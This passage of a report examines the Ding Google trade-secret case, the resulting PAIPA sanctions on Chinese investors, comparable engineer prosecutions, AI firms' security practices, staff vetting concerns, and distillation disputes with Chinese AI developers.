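A Treasury licence gives those partners until 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on 19 January 2027 to complete transactions needed to wind down business with MiraclePlus, the three related entities and certain companies they majority-own, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). The licence does not cover Zhisuan. MiraclePlus usually takes a 7 per cent stake, so most start-ups in its programme are probably not majority-owned and would not face a freeze themselves.

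#### Why the government did not need to prove a benefit to China

PAIPA covers foreigners who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, whether or not the theft benefited a foreign state. The theft must have occurred on or after 5 January 2023, and must be reasonably likely to result in, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

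The law is easier to apply than the espionage statute in other ways. "Knowingly" includes what someone should have known. The executive branch decides, and needs neither a jury nor proof beyond reasonable doubt. The State Department's release cited only the seven theft convictions, according to a summary in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), so the acquittal did not prevent the sanctions.

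The investors were sanctioned under other clauses of PAIPA, which cover anyone who provides significant financial, material or technological support for such a theft, and any entity that a listed person owns or controls. The State Department treated MiraclePlus's seed money as significant support. OFAC lists the two funds as linked to MiraclePlus, which suggests that it used the ownership and control clause for them. EconoTimes notes that none of this establishes that MiraclePlus itself took Google's material.

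Prosecutors never charged MiraclePlus and had alleged that Ding deceived it to get into its programme, but the sanctions punish the company for funding him. The law allows this because the clause on support does not contain the word "knowingly". MiraclePlus had some reason to ask questions, since Ding's application advertised his experience with Google's internal technology, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). But founders normally mention having worked for Google, and that experience does not show that he stole anything.

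The dates also complicate the sanctions. Ding had uploaded nearly 600 of the 1,255 documents by July 2022, before PAIPA existed, so only uploads from 5 January 2023 onward can count. Zhisuan can still qualify for sanctions, because the law covers those who benefit from a theft afterwards. The case against MiraclePlus is less clear. It signed its investment agreement in November 2023, more than six months after the main series of uploads ended, and support for a theft would ordinarily come before or during it. The clause on support also covers goods or services provided to benefit from a theft, but it does not obviously cover a later investment.

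The government might also have struggled to prove in court that Zhisuan benefited, because it had no evidence that Ding opened the notes again. ABC News reported that the State Department instead cited his claims that the company could replicate Google's infrastructure. Those claims may have helped him raise money even if he never used the files.

The State Department and the judge also disagreed sharply about how serious the theft was. Chhabria called it feeble in August, while the October sanctions required a finding that it posed, or contributed to, a significant threat to the United States. Both views could be right, since a clumsy thief can take important documents. But the department's description of the material as "super intelligence" technology probably makes it sound more advanced than it was, since the files described chips, network cards and data centre software.

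#### Beijing's response

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions on 20 October and called them "egregious". It said they severely harmed the legitimate rights of Chinese businesses and urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practice". It also said that China's progress in AI came from its own research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The ministry promised "necessary measures" in response but did not specify them.

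## Other prosecutions and the debate over how well AI companies guard their technology

### Other criminal cases

US prosecutors have brought several other cases against engineers over AI or chip technology. Anthony Levandowski and Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty. The charges against Samaneh Ghandali and Abdulrahman Alfozan are still allegations.

| Defendant and employer | Material | How the company noticed | Charge | Outcome |
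|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski, Google | Thousands of files on self-driving cars | A supplier's misdirected email, by the company's account | 33 counts of trade secret theft | Guilty plea to one count; 18 months in prison (2020); pardon (2021) |
| Zhang, Apple | Circuit board design for a self-driving car | Checks on his devices after he resigned | One count of trade secret theft | Guilty plea (2022); 120 days in prison (2024) |
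| Ghandali and two relatives, Google and two other companies | Allegedly, files on phone processors | Google's monitoring systems | 14 counts of conspiracy, theft and obstruction | Indictment (February 2026) |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegedly, talk in an executive meeting room | Staff found a hidden recorder | Intercepting oral communications | Arrest (October 2026); judge allowed release on bond |

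Levandowski worked on the Google project that became Waymo, then briefly led Uber's rival project. NDTV reported that he moved more than 14,000 files to his laptop while negotiating with Uber. Waymo said in its 2017 lawsuit against Uber that a supplier had mistakenly sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own. The U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* that the only document Levandowski admitted stealing tracked the Google project's weekly progress. Judge William Alsup nonetheless called the case "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he began his sentence, according to Tech Brew's *Self-driving Engineer Anthony Levandowski Receives Presidential Pardon* (2021).

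Apple reacted faster when Zhang resigned on 30 April 2018, saying he wanted to be near his sick mother in China. It cut off his access at once and found that his network activity had jumped over the previous three days, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018). It also found that he had moved 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's laptop, and cameras had filmed him taking circuit boards and a server, Fortune (2022) reported. FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport that July as he was leaving for China, where he had joined an electric car company. A burst of downloads just before a resignation is much easier to spot than Ding's copying, which he spread over a year. But Apple also examined Zhang's devices without waiting for a tip, whereas Google first accepted Ding's signed statement.

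The Ghandali case also involves a signed statement. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that the technology is Google's Tensor processor for Pixel phones, a different product from the TPU. All three defendants are Iranian nationals. Prosecutors allege that Ghandali and her sister sent Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. Google's systems detected Ghandali's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She then signed an affidavit stating that she had not shared confidential information outside Google.

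Prosecutors say the affidavit was false. They allege that she and her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, then photographed hundreds of screens of confidential material, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The night before they flew to Iran that December, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen. If this account is right, Google's monitoring could detect someone sending files directly, in the same year that it missed Ding's converted notes. Photographs of a screen are even harder to detect because there is no file transfer to log.

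The U.S. Department of Justice did not charge economic espionage in that case, even though the defendants allegedly opened some of the material in Iran. Taking a secret to a hostile country does not by itself prove intent to help its government.

In the most recent case, prosecutors say that Alfozan hid a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Staff found it around 30 September 2026, two days after it was installed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Because the charge is interception, prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone in the room discussed a trade secret.

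Prosecutors have also tried to connect Alfozan to the Saudi state. They allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which Alfozan's wife and son left the country, CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported. In October investigators were considering an economic espionage charge but had not filed one, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). A magistrate judge agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail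 in alleged spying case* reported. The link to a foreign state was also the weak point in the case against Ding.

Ding's sentence of just under a year falls between Zhang's and Levandowski's. It still looks fairly light, because Ding went to trial while the other two pleaded guilty, which usually leads to a shorter sentence.

### What officials said about the verdict

After the jury convicted Ding in January, officials presented the case as proof that prosecution works. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said the jury had sent a message that such theft "will not go unpunished". Sanjay Virmani, who runs the FBI's San Francisco office, said the case showed how strongly the bureau collaborates with companies such as Google, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Google's Lee-Anne Mulholland thanked the jury for sending a clear message that stealing trade secrets "has serious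 consequences", Axios reported in *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*.

Virmani's point about collaboration is well supported for the period after Google received the tip, when the company's quick referral let FBI agents reach Ding before he flew to Beijing. Collaboration could not help during the 19 months when Google failed to notice the uploads. The Next Web credited Google with detecting the theft, which is true only in that Google looked after an outsider gave it a reason to.

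The claim about deterrence is weaker. Ding received less than a year, Zhang received four months almost six years after his arrest, and Levandowski received a pardon. Arrest, legal costs and the loss of a career might still deter an engineer who knew of these cases. But the chance of getting caught probably matters more than the length of the sentence, and it can't be estimated from these cases because prosecutors never hear of the thefts that companies miss.

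Some of the statements also went beyond what prosecutors could prove. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Judge Chhabria's ruling on the espionage counts later rejected even a weaker version of that claim. Two years earlier, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, had said the charges illustrated how far affiliates of Chinese companies would go to steal American innovation (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). The trial evidence fits a simpler account, in which Ding took the files on his own initiative to advance his career.

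### Whether AI companies can keep secrets

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to build advanced AI, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the first indictment to argue that AI companies' security was weak. He noted that Ding had got past Google's monitoring by pasting text into Apple Notes, and that Google probably had better security than other AI companies. He said thousands of people had access to the industry's most important secrets, with almost no vetting or internal barriers.

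The trial confirmed what Aschenbrenner said about Ding's method. His comparison of Google with other companies is harder to judge. Google has more money for security than a start-up, but it also has far more employees to watch. Aschenbrenner was most concerned about the methods for training models, which were not among the secrets in Ding's case. Google may guard those methods more closely than its hardware documents.

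Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, offer a more systematic way to judge a company's security. They define five levels by the kind of attacker that a company could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal gangs and the company's own insiders.
4. The routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
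5. The top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Ding was an insider who worked alone and needed no hacking skills, so a company at the third level should have had a good chance of stopping him. Google evidently did not protect these documents to that level in 2022 and 2023.

The RAND levels, however, apply to model weights, which are easier to protect than documents. Most employees can use a model without being able to copy its weights, so a company can keep the weights on a few closely guarded systems. But engineers have to read design documents to do their jobs.

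How easily data can be stolen also depends on its size. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*). A large model's weights take up so much space that stealing them under such a limit would take a long time, but Ding's 1,255 documents would have gone through easily. Anthropic did not claim that its new measures would stop states or sophisticated insiders.

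There is some evidence that companies have improved their security. The Financial Times' *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* (2025) reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could learn about sensitive projects. Its staff also found the recorder within about two days. But file monitoring cannot detect someone recording a meeting, and if the allegations are true, an engineer with no right to attend those meetings was still able to plant a recorder in the room.

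### What documents are worth without know-how

Ding's theft may have done his new company, Zhisuan, little good. Zhisuan could not have made a TPU from Google's specifications, because that takes an advanced chip factory and a complete manufacturing design. It planned to buy Nvidia chips instead, but US export controls restrict sales of the best ones to China.

Documents do not solve that problem. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert American-assembled AI servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the charges are true, the servers were scarce enough in China to be worth smuggling.

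Experience is also scarce, and Ding used his as a selling point. On a slide at his Beijing pitch, he claimed to be one of "fewer than 10 people worldwide" who had built or could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips, The Wire China reported. He was a mid-level engineer, so this was probably an exaggeration, but it suggests that he expected investors to pay for his knowledge as well as for any design he could show them.

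Employees could have legally taken much of that knowledge from Google. They may take their general skills to a new job, and California law voids most agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. They may not take specific trade secrets, even memorised ones, but companies find it much harder to prove that someone remembered a design than that he uploaded it.

No public evidence shows that Zhisuan built a working system. The trial evidence about the company consisted largely of pitches, plans and talks with possible partners. This is a poor test of the documents' value, because Zhisuan had little money and the FBI searched Ding's house about three months after he incorporated the company. A well-funded company with its own chip designers might have learned much more from the same files, but prosecutors offered no evidence that such a company received them.

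Levandowski's case is closer to that situation, because Uber had money and engineers and hired the man who took the files. Uber settled with Waymo by giving stock to Google's parent company and revising its software, as NDTV reported. The settlement shows that Waymo's claim was serious enough for Uber to pay to end it, but does not prove that Uber used the secrets.

Such a claim may be even harder to prove about an AI model. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, asks how a company could show that one stolen file or method had influenced a rival's model. An outsider can compare two circuit boards, but usually cannot tell from a model's answers how its developer trained it.

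In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI said that it discovered the copying in a routine security review after Li left, and that he had admitted it in a handwritten document, PPC Land reported. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had used the secrets, and allowed xAI to amend it. xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI induced xAI's former employees to steal, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

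### Suspicion of Chinese-born staff and the cost of tighter controls

An obvious response to the Ding case would be to vet employees more strictly, but critics have reason to worry that this would mostly mean suspecting people born in China. Chhabria suspected that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country. The Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 and ended it in February 2022, after complaints that it encouraged bias against people of Chinese descent. By then, several of its cases against academics had collapsed.

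Those who favour stricter vetting reply that the risk does not depend on an employee's loyalty. China's government can pressure relatives who still live there, and a 2017 law requires citizens to support its intelligence work. This is a reasonable concern about some employees, but prosecutors did not allege that anyone had coerced Ding.

Excluding Chinese-born engineers would also deprive American AI companies of a large share of their best people. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the think tank MacroPolo, estimated that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some of the engineers turned away would presumably work for Chinese rivals. Qian Xuesen, the missile engineer whose situation Ding's employee compared to their own, went back to China in 1955 after the US government had revoked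 his security clearance and kept him from leaving for about five years.

Nationality would have been a poor guide in the other cases as well. Levandowski took Google's files to an American company, and the defendants in the 2026 cases are Iranian and Saudi. The useful warning signs in Ding's case were his actions, such as moving files to a personal account and having someone else scan his badge, which a company can watch for in every employee.

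Such monitoring has drawbacks. If only one in 100,000 of the six million transfers that Google records each day set off a false alarm, investigators would have to look into 60 innocent employees a day. Limits on access can also slow down work, because an engineer investigating a failed training run may need to understand the chips, the network and the software that connects them. The Financial Times reported that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that colleagues were part of the project before discussing it in shared offices.

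A company can reduce these burdens by applying the strictest limits to a small number of documents, but it has to know which documents matter most. If Ding's lawyers were right that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently, better labelling would be an easy first step that didn't require treating anyone as a suspect.

### Distillation

A rival can also learn from a company's model without taking any of its files. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Vetting employees does not prevent this, because the developer can pose as an ordinary customer.

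In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. To detect the activity, a company would have to link many accounts that each looked ordinary.

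On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

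The Chinese officials have a point, since distillation is common and not in itself illegal. American developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict. Breaking those terms is not automatically trade secret theft. US law generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, and a company may struggle to argue that answers it sells to the public are secret. Using fake accounts could change the legal analysis, because the theft statute also covers obtaining a trade secret by fraud or deception.

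It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, because distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities, but a developer still needs its own chips, engineers and a capable model to train. Distillation also would not have given Zhisuan what Ding took from Google, since a model's answers do not normally contain the confidential designs of the machines it runs on.
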